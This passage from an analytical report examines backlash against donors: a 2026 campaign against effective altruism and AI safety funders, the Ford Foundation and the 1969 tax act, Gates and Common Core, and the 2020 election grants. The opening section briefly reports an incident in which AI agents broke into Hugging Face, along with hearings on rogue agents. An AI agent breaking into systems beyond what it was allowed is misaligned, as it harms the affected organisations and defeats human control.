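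Some of the funding links are real. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Stan (2026) reported the same connection in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The newspaper also wrote that Encode, which helped organise the employees' letter, had disclosed support from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the Future of Life Institute.

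Other links are wrong or overstated. The newspaper claimed that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he co-founded it with several other people and does not lead it. It described Public First as primarily funded by Anthropic, which had supplied only about half of the group's money. It also counted the FRONTIER Act among the reactions to the attack, although the bill's sponsors had published an earlier draft more than a month before the agents broke in.

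The newspaper's best evidence was the timing of the publicity around Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation on a new account with no followers. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, were among three people who shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon must have talked to the Journal beforehand, and a few allies probably knew he was about to post. People who quit in public often arrange this kind of publicity, and nothing the newspaper published shows that a donor paid for or directed it.

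Other facts are evidence against a single plan. OpenAI itself brought in METR and Redwood to investigate, and Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness days before its chief executive was supposed to complete the operation. The employees' letter openly named the two nonprofits that had supported it, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards.

The list of connections can't show whether there was a plan, because it would look much the same either way. People who worry about AI catastrophe have worked for the same few organisations and taken money from the same few donors for over a decade.

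### How the targets replied

People at Anthropic mostly denied belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her colleague Amanda Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also emphasized AI's benefits. The denials may be sincere, but critics could easily answer them because, as Scribner noted, Time magazine had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

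The movement's own organisations responded by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said its ideas were strange enough that people genuinely misinterpreted them, and that the scrutiny was a chance to be more open. In an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, he said global health had received much more money than AI for many years. This was a fair answer to the claim that the movement is only about AI, but it is becoming outdated as Coefficient moves more of its money into AI.

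Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The memo nonetheless presented a rich and well-connected chief executive as the movement's face.

Funders faced a more specific accusation on 14 September, when Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that warnings about AI raised the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and that those shares helped pay for METR, the group that checks Anthropic's models. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it, and added that Forbes had put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May.

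Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said they had not literally gone to Coefficient. Moskovitz's answer addresses personal enrichment but not the institutional conflict, since a rise in Anthropic's value still gives his philanthropy more to spend. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free for testing.

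### Official action, and threats against other nonprofits

By late November, no tax case, congressional inquiry or contracting decision against an AI safety funder or one of its nonprofit grantees appears to have become public. The government could still have acted without the public knowing, because tax law keeps audits confidential and an agency can stop inviting a group without announcing it. Hegseth's threat to cancel a contract was an official action, but it was directed at a company and came months before the September campaign.

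In the investigations that did begin in those months, officials asked whether AI companies had been careful enough, which is roughly what safety groups wanted them to ask. The Federal Trade Commission was looking into hacking incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about that attack.

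Other nonprofits faced more serious threats. In a letter to the Treasury published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators cited a New York Post report that officials were drawing up a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups. The report named the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The senators reminded the Treasury that it is a crime for senior officials to ask the tax service to audit a particular organisation.

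In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was preparing an executive order to declare that some nonprofits had terrorist ties, under a provision of a 2003 law that immediately suspends their tax exemption. A group could not contest the suspension on tax grounds and would probably have to sue to show that it had no such ties, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations*. Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* quotes warning signs from Trump's 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism, including anti-capitalism and extremism on migration, race and gender. The quoted signs don't include AI, and press coverage of the planned order has named no AI safety group.

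The threat closest to AI came from two Republican House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar. On 22 September they asked the Treasury to investigate whether groups tied to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai, had paid for campaigns against American data centres. According to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), they also asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of foreign money. Moskovitz and Tuna use donor-advised funds too, but their money is American and the letter did not target them. It is still a risk to AI safety donors because Trump had just told his followers that the people who oppose data centres are the same people who warn about AI.

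### What the campaign achieved

If the campaign aimed to make Americans less worried about AI, it seems to have failed. Forlini reported that anti-AI feeling had apparently grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after his poll mentioned the risk from China, one of the administration's main arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who relayed Shor's results, supports AI safety but doubted that opinion had moved quite as far as the polls suggested.

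The effect of the campaign itself is much harder to determine. Officials attacked effective altruism because worry about AI was already rising, and the news that caused the worry continued through the same weeks. The attacks might have slowed the growth of public concern, drawn attention to the warnings, or made no difference outside Washington. Pollsters also don't appear to have asked the public about effective altruism itself, which Futrelle thinks most Americans have never heard of. Comparing Republicans who had seen the attacks with those who hadn't would help to estimate the campaign's effect.

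On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, seven Democrats and three Republicans still released a letter urging House leaders to take up AI safety legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The House then went into recess until after the midterms, so the letter had no quick result.

Safety groups also gained access to politicians. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, said he had planned to meet one representative, but about six came by with urgent questions. METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, despite the attacks on the group's funding. But Mowshowitz noticed that the newly interested lawmakers were mostly Democrats. Nobody has published figures on whether Republican offices or federal agencies became less willing to meet safety groups.

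Even Trump's hostility to Amodei did not last. Within days of the memo, Trump invited him to a private dinner, and then told reporters that "Dario has been fantastic". On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside review. Mowshowitz called it real progress and predicted that Trump's view of Amodei would change again several times within a year (thezvi, *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*). Trump accepted some of what safety advocates had asked for, but the accord is voluntary and no regulator can enforce it.

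The personal truce also did little for the nonprofits. Amodei could repair his company's relations with the president over dinner, but the think tanks and fellowships that the campaign had described as part of a conspiracy had no such opportunity. In November, AFP was still reporting bitter criticism from the administration. Democrats won both houses, so in January Republican chairmen will lose their power to investigate the movement's donors. Trump will still control the IRS and federal contracts, and in November he made Stephen Miller, the main author of the domestic terrorism memorandum, his chief of staff.

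## The Ford Foundation and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

The 2026 attacks on effective altruism appear to have led to no official action against AI safety donors. In 1969, by contrast, Congress restricted what all American foundations could do, partly out of anger at a few Ford Foundation grants. Most of those restrictions still apply.

Ford was the largest foundation in the country. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been* puts its assets at nearly $4 billion in 1968, more than three times those of the second-largest, the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1966 Ford hired McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, as its president. That August he called equality for black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. By the Rockefeller Archive Center's count, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending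 in 1965 to 40% in 1970.

### Cleveland, Brooklyn and the Kennedy aides

In July 1967 Ford gave a grant to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group that had turned towards black nationalism. Ford's annual report lists the grant as $175,000, but its grant file records $475,000. The money paid for training in community work and a voter registration drive in the city's black neighbourhoods. Ford's staff hoped to steer a militant group towards what they called "constructive action". The New York Times reported the grant on its front page and pointed out that the drive might help Carl Stokes, a black candidate for mayor.

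Stokes won that November by 1,851 votes and became the first black mayor of a major American city. Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021), an article from a conservative think tank, cites a history of the Cleveland branch for the figure of over 25,000 newly registered voters, nearly three-quarters of them black. The number of new black voters was therefore about ten times Stokes's margin. Some would have registered without Ford's money and some surely didn't vote, but the grant may well have decided the election.

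Also in 1967, Ford funded a school decentralisation experiment that gave residents of Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a mostly black part of Brooklyn, more control over eight schools. Community groups involved in the project had about 20 unionised teachers removed, and in 1968 the teachers' union went on strike across New York City. According to Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969*, antisemitic pamphlets also circulated in the district, where many of the teachers were Jewish. The dispute broke up a long-standing political alliance between black and Jewish New Yorkers.

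The third controversy concerned Ford's awards to eight former aides to Senator Robert Kennedy, who was murdered in 1968. The awards totaled $131,000 and paid for up to a year of travel, study or whatever else the aides wished. The Times reported them on 13 February 1969, five days before Congress opened hearings on foundations.

These were small sums for Ford. Even using the higher figure for the Cleveland CORE grant, that grant and the Kennedy awards totaled about $600,000. In 1966 Ford had given the National Urban League, a moderate civil rights group, $1.5 million for housing projects alone.

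### Eight years of complaints about tax avoidance

Congress had older reasons to distrust foundations. A business owner could give shares in the family firm to a foundation, deduct the gift from taxable income, avoid estate tax on the shares and keep controlling them as head of the foundation. Business Week wrote in 1960 that the "real motive behind most private foundations is keeping control of wealth". Some donors went further. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) describes a typewriter manufacturer who allegedly sold his house to his own medical research foundation for over $230,000 and kept living there while the foundation paid his servants.

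Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, began investigating foundations in 1961 and published over 5,000 pages on them. His figures were often unreliable, and members of the tax-writing committees detested him. Troyer (2000) recalls in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* that when he and his Treasury colleagues were drafting their own report, a senior congressional aide warned them that praising Patman would ruin its chances. They therefore reduced his credit to one footnote in tiny type.

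For its 1965 report, the Treasury surveyed about 1,300 foundations. It admired foundations in general but found serious abuses at a minority. The surveyed foundations held 213 stakes of 20% or more in businesses, and about half of these stakes had paid the foundation nothing that year, so donors had taken large tax deductions for gifts that brought charity no income. The Treasury recommended a ban on dealings between foundations and their insiders, a minimum annual payout and a cap on business holdings.

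Congress did nothing about the report for four years. Then in January 1969 the Treasury secretary, Joseph Barr, testified that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no income tax, and public demand for tax reform surged. The House Ways and Means Committee scheduled hearings for February and made foundations the first topic.

### Bundy before the committee

Patman, the first witness on 18 February, asked for a 20% tax on foundations' gross income and mocked one of the Mellon family's foundations for studying medieval tombstones in Bosnia. He also brought up Cleveland and the Kennedy awards, and asked whether the giant foundations were "on the road to becoming political machines".

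The next day John Rooney, a Democratic congressman from Brooklyn, told the committee about his primary race against Frederick Richmond, a rich industrialist. Richmond had announced grants from his own foundation while campaigning at churches, synagogues and community groups. Rooney had won, but he warned the committee members that the same thing would probably happen in their districts.

Bundy testified on the third day. John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, asked how the Kennedy awards fitted a foundation set up for educational, scientific or charitable purposes. Bundy replied that they were educational. Byrnes said they looked more like severance pay, and complained that a handful of people were deciding how to use what might otherwise be public money.

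Bundy said of Cleveland that Ford never considered how a registration drive might affect a particular candidate. Members did not believe him, and the Times had raised the question on its front page four months before the vote. Martha Griffiths, a Michigan Democrat, argued with him about whether the foundation existed for charity or to avoid taxes and keep the car company under family control.

Bundy's staff had prepared him with a notebook on 19 controversial grants, but Fishman calls his testimony "unyielding, unconvincing, and defensive". Fishman quotes a committee member who had arrived friendly to foundations and left thinking they would have to be "brought down a peg". Bundy later said that he had been tired and that the most important thing with congressmen was to be good-humoured.

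Other witnesses did not help the foundations either. John D. Rockefeller III told the committee that he gave away so much that he had owed no income tax since 1961, but voluntarily paid 5 to 10%. He seems to have meant this as evidence of good faith, but to members whose constituents had no such choice, it sounded like a rich man setting his own tax rate. Most of the foundations' witnesses blamed any problems on a few wrongdoers and said that better enforcement of existing law would be enough. Troyer, who also testified, thought that these denials steadily increased the committee's hostility.

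### What the act did

The House passed the Tax Reform Act by 394 to 30 in August, and the Senate passed its version by 69 to 22 in December, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970). President Nixon signed it on 30 December. The origins given in the table come mostly from Troyer, who relied partly on conversations with congressional staff in 1969.

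| Subject | Rule in the 1969 act | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | No financial dealings, in general, between a foundation and its major donors, managers or their families, even on fair terms | Treasury report |
| Payout | Distribute all income each year, and at least 6% of the value of investment assets | Treasury report, which had suggested 3 to 3.5% |
| Business holdings | A foundation and its insiders may together own only 20% of a company's voting stock, with some exceptions | Treasury report |
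| Investment income | A yearly tax of 4% | The committee's distrust of foundations |
| Lobbying | A penalty tax on spending to influence legislation | Ocean Hill-Brownsville, and perhaps other Ford grants |
| Voter registration | Only nonpartisan drives in five or more states that are not confined to one election period | Cleveland |
| Election campaigns | A penalty tax on spending to influence an election | Richmond's campaign against Rooney |
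| Grants to individuals for travel or study | Fair selection procedures that the tax service has approved in advance | The Kennedy awards |
| Certain grants to organisations | Track how the grantee spends the money and report on it | Careless bookkeeping by Ford's grantees in Ocean Hill-Brownsville |

The act also made the rules much easier to enforce. Before 1969 the main penalty for misconduct was loss of tax exemption, which was so drastic that officials rarely used it. The act introduced penalty taxes that rise if a foundation does not correct the violation.

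The House had wanted a 7.5% tax on foundations' investment income, which its committee described as partly a fee for supervising them. But the money went into general revenue, and Congress never used it to pay for supervision.

The harshest proposal, to limit the lifespan of foundations, failed. Patman had long wanted a limit of 25 years, and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, the future vice president's father, pressed for this in the Finance Committee. He got a compromise under which foundations would lose their tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected it on 5 December by 69 votes to 15, after Walter Mondale led the defence of foundations.

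Congress has since changed the minimum payout to 5% of investment assets, and by 2000 it had cut the tax on investment income to 1 or 2%. The limits on self-dealing, business holdings, political activity and grants to individuals remain in force, and they apply to both Ford and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A private foundation still cannot fund a voter registration drive in a single city, like the one Ford funded in Cleveland.

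### How much of the act Ford caused

The financial rules would very probably have passed without Ford. The Treasury had recommended them in 1965, before Bundy arrived and before any of the disputed grants. The committee also warmly received the former Treasury lawyers who explained them at the hearings. Troyer helped write the Treasury's report and so has a reason to stress its importance, but its recommendations do closely match this part of the act.

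The limits on lobbying, voter registration and individual grants owe much more to Ford. The Treasury had not asked for them. In 1954 the majority on a House committee had recommended banning all political activity by foundations, and Congress had ignored the recommendation. By 1969, however, members had recent examples of such activity, some involving elections. These limits are therefore the provisions most likely to have been a backlash against Ford. But Rooney's story would probably have produced the electioneering rule by itself, and it might have led a nervous committee to restrict registration drives as well.

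Responsibility for the tax on investment income is harder to assign. Alan Pifer, then head of the Carnegie Corporation, another large foundation, said decades later that much of the scrutiny "really revolved around Bundy and his arrogance" (Capital Research Center). Troyer accepts that Bundy antagonised the committee but calls it a myth that he was responsible for the whole law, because members were also reacting to Patman's publicity, the Treasury's findings and the other witnesses' denials. Foundations also faced a scandal that did not involve Ford when Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court in May, after the public learned that a financier's family foundation had promised him $20,000 a year for life.

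Some of the hostility to Ford was a reaction to its support for racial equality. White supremacists were threatening to boycott Ford cars in August 1966, within days of Bundy's speech on racial equality and before any of the three controversies. Fishman adds that registering black voters threatened Southern politicians, whose seniority gave them control of congressional committees. A foundation that wanted black citizens to vote could not have avoided this opposition entirely, though it could have paid for a registration drive across several cities instead of in a single city during a close mayoral race. The Kennedy awards were a much easier mistake to avoid, because they advanced none of Ford's policy aims and looked like a favour to one political family.

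### Why foundations that made none of these grants paid too

The Treasury's 1965 study counted 14,865 private foundations, according to *Failures and the Future of Private Foundation Governance*. Very few are likely to have done anything like what Ford did in Cleveland. But Congress wrote the rules for a legal category defined by where an organisation's money comes from, so they covered both Ford and a family fund that gave only to hospitals.

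Troyer explains that neither the Treasury nor Congress could find a workable way to tell in advance which foundations would commit the financial abuses. Almost any foundation that one donor controlled could be misused in the same way. That reasoning doesn't apply to the limits on grants, which he says came from "an exceedingly small set of cases". Congress applied those limits to all foundations because by then it distrusted them all. J. George Harrar, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, complained of "discriminatory taxation" in his report for 1969 (Capital Research Center).

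The House's definition of a private foundation was broad enough to include the Brookings Institution and the Urban Coalition, which had objected to many of the committee's proposals (*Foundation Tax Issues*, 1969). CORE, which had run the Cleveland registration drive, was a public charity, so the new limit on such drives did not apply to it. In 1976 Congress loosened the lobbying rules for public charities but deliberately excluded private foundations.

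The act's effect on what foundations were willing to fund is disputed, and nobody could count the grants that cautious trustees never made. The historian Stanley Katz thought it frightened the major foundations into being "ostentatiously careful" about controversial subjects (Capital Research Center). Seven years after the act, Wadsworth wrote in *Private Foundations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969* that nobody knew its total effects, though it had removed almost all the tax incentives for starting a new foundation. Pifer, looking back in the late 1990s, saw no continuing damage.

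Ford adapted more easily than a small foundation could have. It never funded CORE again, and by 1970 its staff had turned to civil rights litigation and public interest law, which the limit on lobbying did not cover. By 1976 it had spent nearly $31 million on public interest law organisations.

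## The Gates Foundation and the Common Core school standards

The 1969 act taxed foundations' attempts to influence legislation but left them many other ways to change policy. Four decades later, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation spent more than $200 million on creating and promoting the Common Core, shared standards for what American pupils should know in maths and English. Forty-five states and the District of Columbia adopted it within two years. The name then became so unpopular that governors of small and large states promised to drop the Common Core, but most states kept most of the content.

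### What the foundation paid for

The Common Core lists the skills a pupil should have in each school year. In maths, pupils have to solve problems in several ways and explain their answers. In English, they read more nonfiction and back up their arguments with evidence. States and school districts still choose the textbooks and teaching methods. Two associations developed the standards, one of state governors and one of the heads of state education departments (the Council of Chief State School Officers).

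In the summer of 2008 the council's director, Gene Wilhoit, and David Coleman, an advocate of common standards, visited Bill and Melinda Gates near Seattle. They argued that standards varied so much between states that a high school diploma had lost its meaning, and that the fragmented market discouraged publishers and software developers from trying anything new. Some weeks later, Gates agreed to pay. Lyndsey Layton described the meeting and the grants that followed in a June 2014 investigation for the Washington Post, which Portside republished as *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution*.

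The foundation already favoured the idea. It had joined another education funder, the Broad Foundation, in "Ed in '08", a campaign to get candidates in the 2008 elections to support higher and more uniform standards. Education Week (2015) put the campaign's projected cost at $60 million.

Layton reported these grants, some of which overlap:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's government, advocacy groups and business groups | At least $15 million | Training teachers, buying materials and building public support |
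| Hunt Institute, led by a former Democratic governor | Over $5 million | Advocacy in state capitals |
| 24 states | $2.7 million | Help with applications for federal grants |
| Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a conservative think tank | $959,116 | A study that called the proposed standards "clearly superior" to many states' own |
| Foundation of the National Education Association, a teachers' union | $501,580 | Putting the standards into practice in Kentucky |
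| Foundation of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce | $476,553 | A video, sample emails and other material for employers |

The foundation also gave money to the other big teachers' union, the US Chamber of Commerce, the liberal Center for American Progress and conservatives affiliated with the American Legislative Exchange Council. These groups rarely agreed on other issues. The foundation's head of policy directed weekly calls that the Hunt Institute held for more than a dozen organisations, many of them Gates grantees. The participants discussed which states were wavering and who should travel to testify. Gates denied buying anyone's support and said the foundation paid people to look into things.

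Sarah Reckhow, who studies education philanthropy at Michigan State University, told Layton that funders usually try an idea on a small scale, let outside researchers test it, and only then promote it. In this case the foundation paid for the standards and their promotion at the same time.

### How the states adopted it so quickly

The Obama administration's Race to the Top contest gave states a financial reason to act quickly by offering $4.3 billion in education grants during a recession. States that adopted high standards had the best chance of winning. An early draft of the rules mentioned the Common Core by name. Wilhoit asked the official in charge to remove the reference because federal involvement would "cause people to be real suspicious". She did, and the final rules let states use their own standards if their public universities vouched for them. Most states chose the easier option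 of adopting the Common Core. According to the encyclopaedia article *Common Core State Standards Initiative*, 41 states promised in their applications to adopt common standards.

The first applications were due in January 2010, about six months before the final text of the standards came out, and states had to promise to adopt the standards by August. Kentucky adopted them in February. Adoption can take five years, but states finished it in months, and in many of them legislators never voted on the standards, so the 1969 limit on lobbying, which covers legislation, probably didn't apply to much of the campaign. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, itself a Gates grantee, said that people were distracted by the financial crisis and the fight over health care, and that states "saw a chance to have a crack at a couple of million bucks".

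Several officials who shaped the administration's education policy had come from the foundation or groups it funded. They included the education secretary's first chief of staff and the head of Race to the Top. Layton concluded that it was hard to tell how much the foundation and the administration had influenced each other.

### Opposition from the right and the left

Hardly anyone objected until the summer of 2013, when local Tea Party groups began protesting against what they saw as a federal takeover of schools. Some called the standards "Obamacore". Their complaint was partly right, because although the federal government did not require any state to join, it offered incentives. Besides the grants, it made it easier for states with such standards to avoid the penalties in No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law on school testing.

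Republican politicians who had backed the standards changed sides. Bobby Jindal, the governor of Louisiana, strongly supported the standards in 2010. By 2014 he was trying to pull the state out, and when the legislature refused, he issued an executive order to leave the tests shared with other states and joined a lawsuit against the state board of education. Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma repealed the standards that spring. According to WGBH (2014), states that dropped the standards faced costs of tens of millions of dollars for new standards and materials and for retraining.

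On the left, critics objected mainly to testing. New York's branch of the National Education Association withdrew its support for the standards as the state was applying them. The American Federation of Teachers, another Gates grantee, wanted to pause all consequences from the new tests. Education Week (2016) found that the backlash was strongest in places that used pupils' scores to evaluate teachers. Newsday reported that parents kept their children out of the tests in record numbers.

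Critics on the left also attacked the foundation's role. The education historian Diane Ravitch (2014) called the campaign "the closest thing to an educational coup" in American history. In *From Common Core, to Vergara, to VAM, Gates Foundation Fingerprints Everywhere*, Cody (2014) complained that people who pointed out the foundation's funding were often dismissed as conspiracy theorists. Others suspected a commercial motive. In February 2014, Microsoft announced that it would put Common Core materials from the publisher Pearson on its tablets. Gates said it was "almost outrageous" to suggest that his support was anything but philanthropy. The tablet deal shows that Microsoft stood to gain, but not that Gates funded the standards for that reason.

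Jay Greene, who ran the education reform department at the University of Arkansas, thought the foundation's dominance of education policy discouraged people from telling Gates that his ideas were bad. Something similar happened in Kentucky, where the state's education commissioner rebuked the president of a local teachers' union for complaining early on that there were too many standards to teach well.

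The opponents had money too. Bellwether, an education consultancy, noted in response to Layton's article that the opposition had started out diffuse but was now organised, though it probably still had less money than the supporters.

### What the polls found

The best record of public opinion is the yearly poll by Education Next, an education policy journal. From 2014 the journal also ran an experiment, asking one random part of the sample about the "Common Core" and another about standards "that are the same across the states", without the name. The table shows the share in favour. The figures come from Education Next's *No Common Opinion on the Common Core* for the first two years and *The 2017 EdNext Poll on School Reform* (2017) for the third. Those for the last year come from Henderson, Houston and colleagues' *Public Support Grows for Higher Teacher Pay and Expanded School Choice* (2020)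 and the news site The 74.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | All adults, without the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 65% | 57% | 64% | – |
| 2014 | 53% | 43% | 63% | 68% |
| 2017 | 41% | 32% | 49% | 61% |
| 2019 | 50% | 46% | 52% | 66% |

Public opposition to the Common Core rose from 13% in 2013 to 42% in 2016, when it equalled support. Teachers' support fell even faster than the public's, from 76% in 2013 to 46% in 2014.

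When the name "Common Core" was left out of the question in 2017, 64% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favoured common standards. The name had an even larger effect in Louisiana after Jindal's campaign. Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core* describes a 2015 survey there in which 22% of Republicans supported the standards by name, while 71% supported them when the name was left out.

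The absolute levels of support are less reliable. A PDK/Gallup poll in 2014 found only 33% in favour and 60% against. WFSU (2014) attributed the gap between the two polls to Education Next's question, which included the popular idea that the standards would be used to hold schools accountable. But both halves of Education Next's sample heard that phrase, so it can't explain the effect of the name.

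Many people misunderstood the standards they were judging. Only 43% of adults in the 2014 poll had heard of the Common Core. Among those who had, just 15% knew that the federal government would not receive individual pupils' test data. In Louisiana, 59% believed that the federal government chose the textbooks.

### What the opponents won, and what survived

The research firm Abt Associates counted 46 states that had adopted at least some of the standards. By January 2017, eight of them had repealed or withdrawn from the standards, 21 had revised or were revising them, and 17 had changed nothing (Sparks, 2017). In February 2020, the Education Commission of the States, which advises state policymakers, listed seven states with replacement standards and 39 states plus the District of Columbia still using the Common Core or a revised version. It warned that the number of states that had undone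 the standards was difficult to count exactly, because several had revised them instead of replacing them.

Abt found that officials in nine of the revising states had left more than three-quarters of the standards unchanged. Achieve, a nonprofit, separately reviewed 24 states and found all the main features of the English standards in 20 of them. Maths varied more, and five states lacked elements that Achieve considered necessary. Education Week (2017) pointed out that most of Achieve's criteria came from the Common Core. The review is therefore a good test of how much of the Common Core had survived, but a poor test of the new standards' quality. Achieve had also helped lead the original campaign and was pleased with the result.

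In 2014 Florida revised the Common Core standards, renamed them and deleted every reference to the Common Core from state law. In 2019 a new governor ordered the state to remove the Common Core from its schools, and Florida adopted another set of standards in 2020. Education Week (2020) observed that politicians had been announcing the end of the standards for years "without changing them very much". New York also revised its version and renamed it the "Next Generation Learning Standards".

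Alaska never joined the Common Core. It wrote its own standards in 2012, which its education commissioner described as "substantially similar" to the Common Core. In 2014 its legislature still barred the education department from spending money to implement the Common Core.

A policy can therefore keep most of its content after losing its name. This gave the Common Core's backers only part of what they wanted, because they had also hoped to make states comparable. Two groups of states had planned to share tests based on the standards. One shrank from 24 states in 2012 to 13 and the other from 28 to 21, according to an undated report by the liberal news site ThinkProgress. When states use different tests, parents and officials can't easily compare results between them, even if pupils are learning the same things.

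The opponents' most lasting victory may be a clause in the Every Student Succeeds Act, which Congress passed in December 2015. The clause forbids the Department of Education to "influence, incentivize, or coerce" states into adopting the Common Core or any other standards that many states share. Future advocates of common standards, including those with no connection to Gates, can't use federal grants to encourage adoption as the Common Core's supporters did.

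It is unclear whether pupils benefited. Tom Loveless of the Brookings Institution had found no correlation between the quality of standards and achievement. The critical blog Living in Dialogue contrasted the six-point gain the foundation had cited in one state with flat or falling national scores. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the Common Core.

### Washington, haste or the donor

In May 2016 the foundation's chief executive, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, admitted in a public letter that the foundation had "underestimated the level of resources and support" schools would need. She also regretted missing an early chance to involve teachers, parents and communities, according to EdSurge's *Gates Foundation CEO Admits Common Core Faults and Education Initiative Struggles* (2016). An Education Next writer replied that he had warned of both problems in 2011. The foundation kept supporting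 the standards, and K-12 Dive reported that it would "double down" on them.

Those admissions are about how schools carried out the policy and how advocates explained it. They fit the teachers' revolt better than the Republican one, because teachers whose evaluations depended on an unfamiliar test had a practical reason to object, regardless of who had paid for the standards.

Publicity about Gates's role probably did less than federal involvement to turn Republicans against the standards. Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma had all decided to leave before Layton's article made his role widely known. Some education writers had been criticising his influence for years, but the loudest were on the left, and from 2013 to 2014 support fell by only one point among Democrats, compared with 14 among Republicans. Gates's role, along with the tests, may have contributed to a later fall in Democratic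 support.

Support for No Child Left Behind, an act of Congress, also dropped when pollsters mentioned its name late in George W. Bush's presidency, mainly among Democrats. A policy's name can therefore become a partisan liability without a billionaire behind it. Congress's response in 2015 also suggests that the Common Core backlash did not depend on Gates's funding. In 1969, legislators angry about the Ford Foundation's grants had restricted foundations, but in 2015 Congress restricted the Department of Education, not foundations.

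The pollsters asked people what they believed about the federal government but not what they thought of Gates, which leaves a gap in this evidence. In 2017 Education Next told half its sample that President Trump opposed the Common Core, which raised Republican opposition by five points. It does not appear to have run the same experiment with Gates's funding, which would have been the most direct test of whether knowing about the funding increased opposition.

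The effect of speed is harder to isolate because nearly every state moved fast, in large part to meet federal deadlines. This speed kept opposition low at first, since few people noticed what their state had agreed to. As a result, many parents and teachers first encountered the standards as a finished policy, with new tests on the way. A slower campaign would have drawn some objections earlier, when states could still have changed the text easily, but fewer states might have adopted the standards.

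Even if few opponents cared about Gates, his money helped create what they opposed. Kentucky's education commissioner said the state could not have done it without the foundation, which also helped 24 states apply for the federal grants. Much of the backlash therefore resulted from the foundation's involvement, but much less of it resulted from the foundation's fame. An anonymous donor who paid for the same campaign would probably have met most of the same resistance. Wilhoit had seen the danger while the contest rules were still in draft. Two words were removed from the rules, but the grants remained, and the Common Core was still the easiest way for a state to compete for them.

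## Private grants for the 2020 election and the state bans that followed

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $350 million to help local offices run the 2020 presidential election during the pandemic. Most Republican opponents of the Common Core had attacked the federal government rather than Bill Gates, but critics of these grants targeted Zuckerberg by name, calling the money "Zuckerbucks". Since then, 29 states have banned or restricted private funding of elections. Yet the most careful study of the grants found that they barely affected turnout or the result.

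### Why election offices took private money

Counties, cities and towns run most American elections and pay most of the cost. The federal government has no permanent fund for elections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Funding for Election Administration* (2026). In 2020 the pandemic added the cost of protective equipment, higher pay for poll workers, and staff and machines to process far more mail ballots. Many offices had spent the year's budget months before November. Hing, Robinson and colleagues (2020) reported in *How private money helped save the election* that Congress provided $400 million in March, about a tenth of what some officials said they needed, and that a second aid bill failed over the summer.

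The Center for Tech and Civic Life, a Chicago nonprofit that helps election officials use technology, had revenue of $1.4 million in 2019. Zuckerberg and Chan promised it $250 million in September 2020 and another $100 million in October. They gave through a donor-advised fund, which could have kept their names private, but they announced the gifts themselves. They also committed up to $69.5 million to a second nonprofit, the Center for Election Innovation & Research, which made grants to state governments for voter education.

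The Center for Tech and Civic Life funded some 2,500 election offices in about eight weeks. Its grants reached every state except Louisiana, whose Republican attorney general claimed such grants broke state law. The center's *Election Officials Made Democracy Happen in 2020* (2021) says over 70% of the recipients served fewer than 25,000 voters.

Chester County, outside Philadelphia, received $2.5 million, more than its elections budget for the year. It bought 14 ballot drop boxes, body cameras for the staff who emptied them, and equipment to process mail ballots. The county processed 150,000 mail ballots in 36 hours, which its acting director of voter services said would otherwise have taken a week or longer. Minneapolis rented 70,000 square feet of its convention centre to count absentee ballots in one place.

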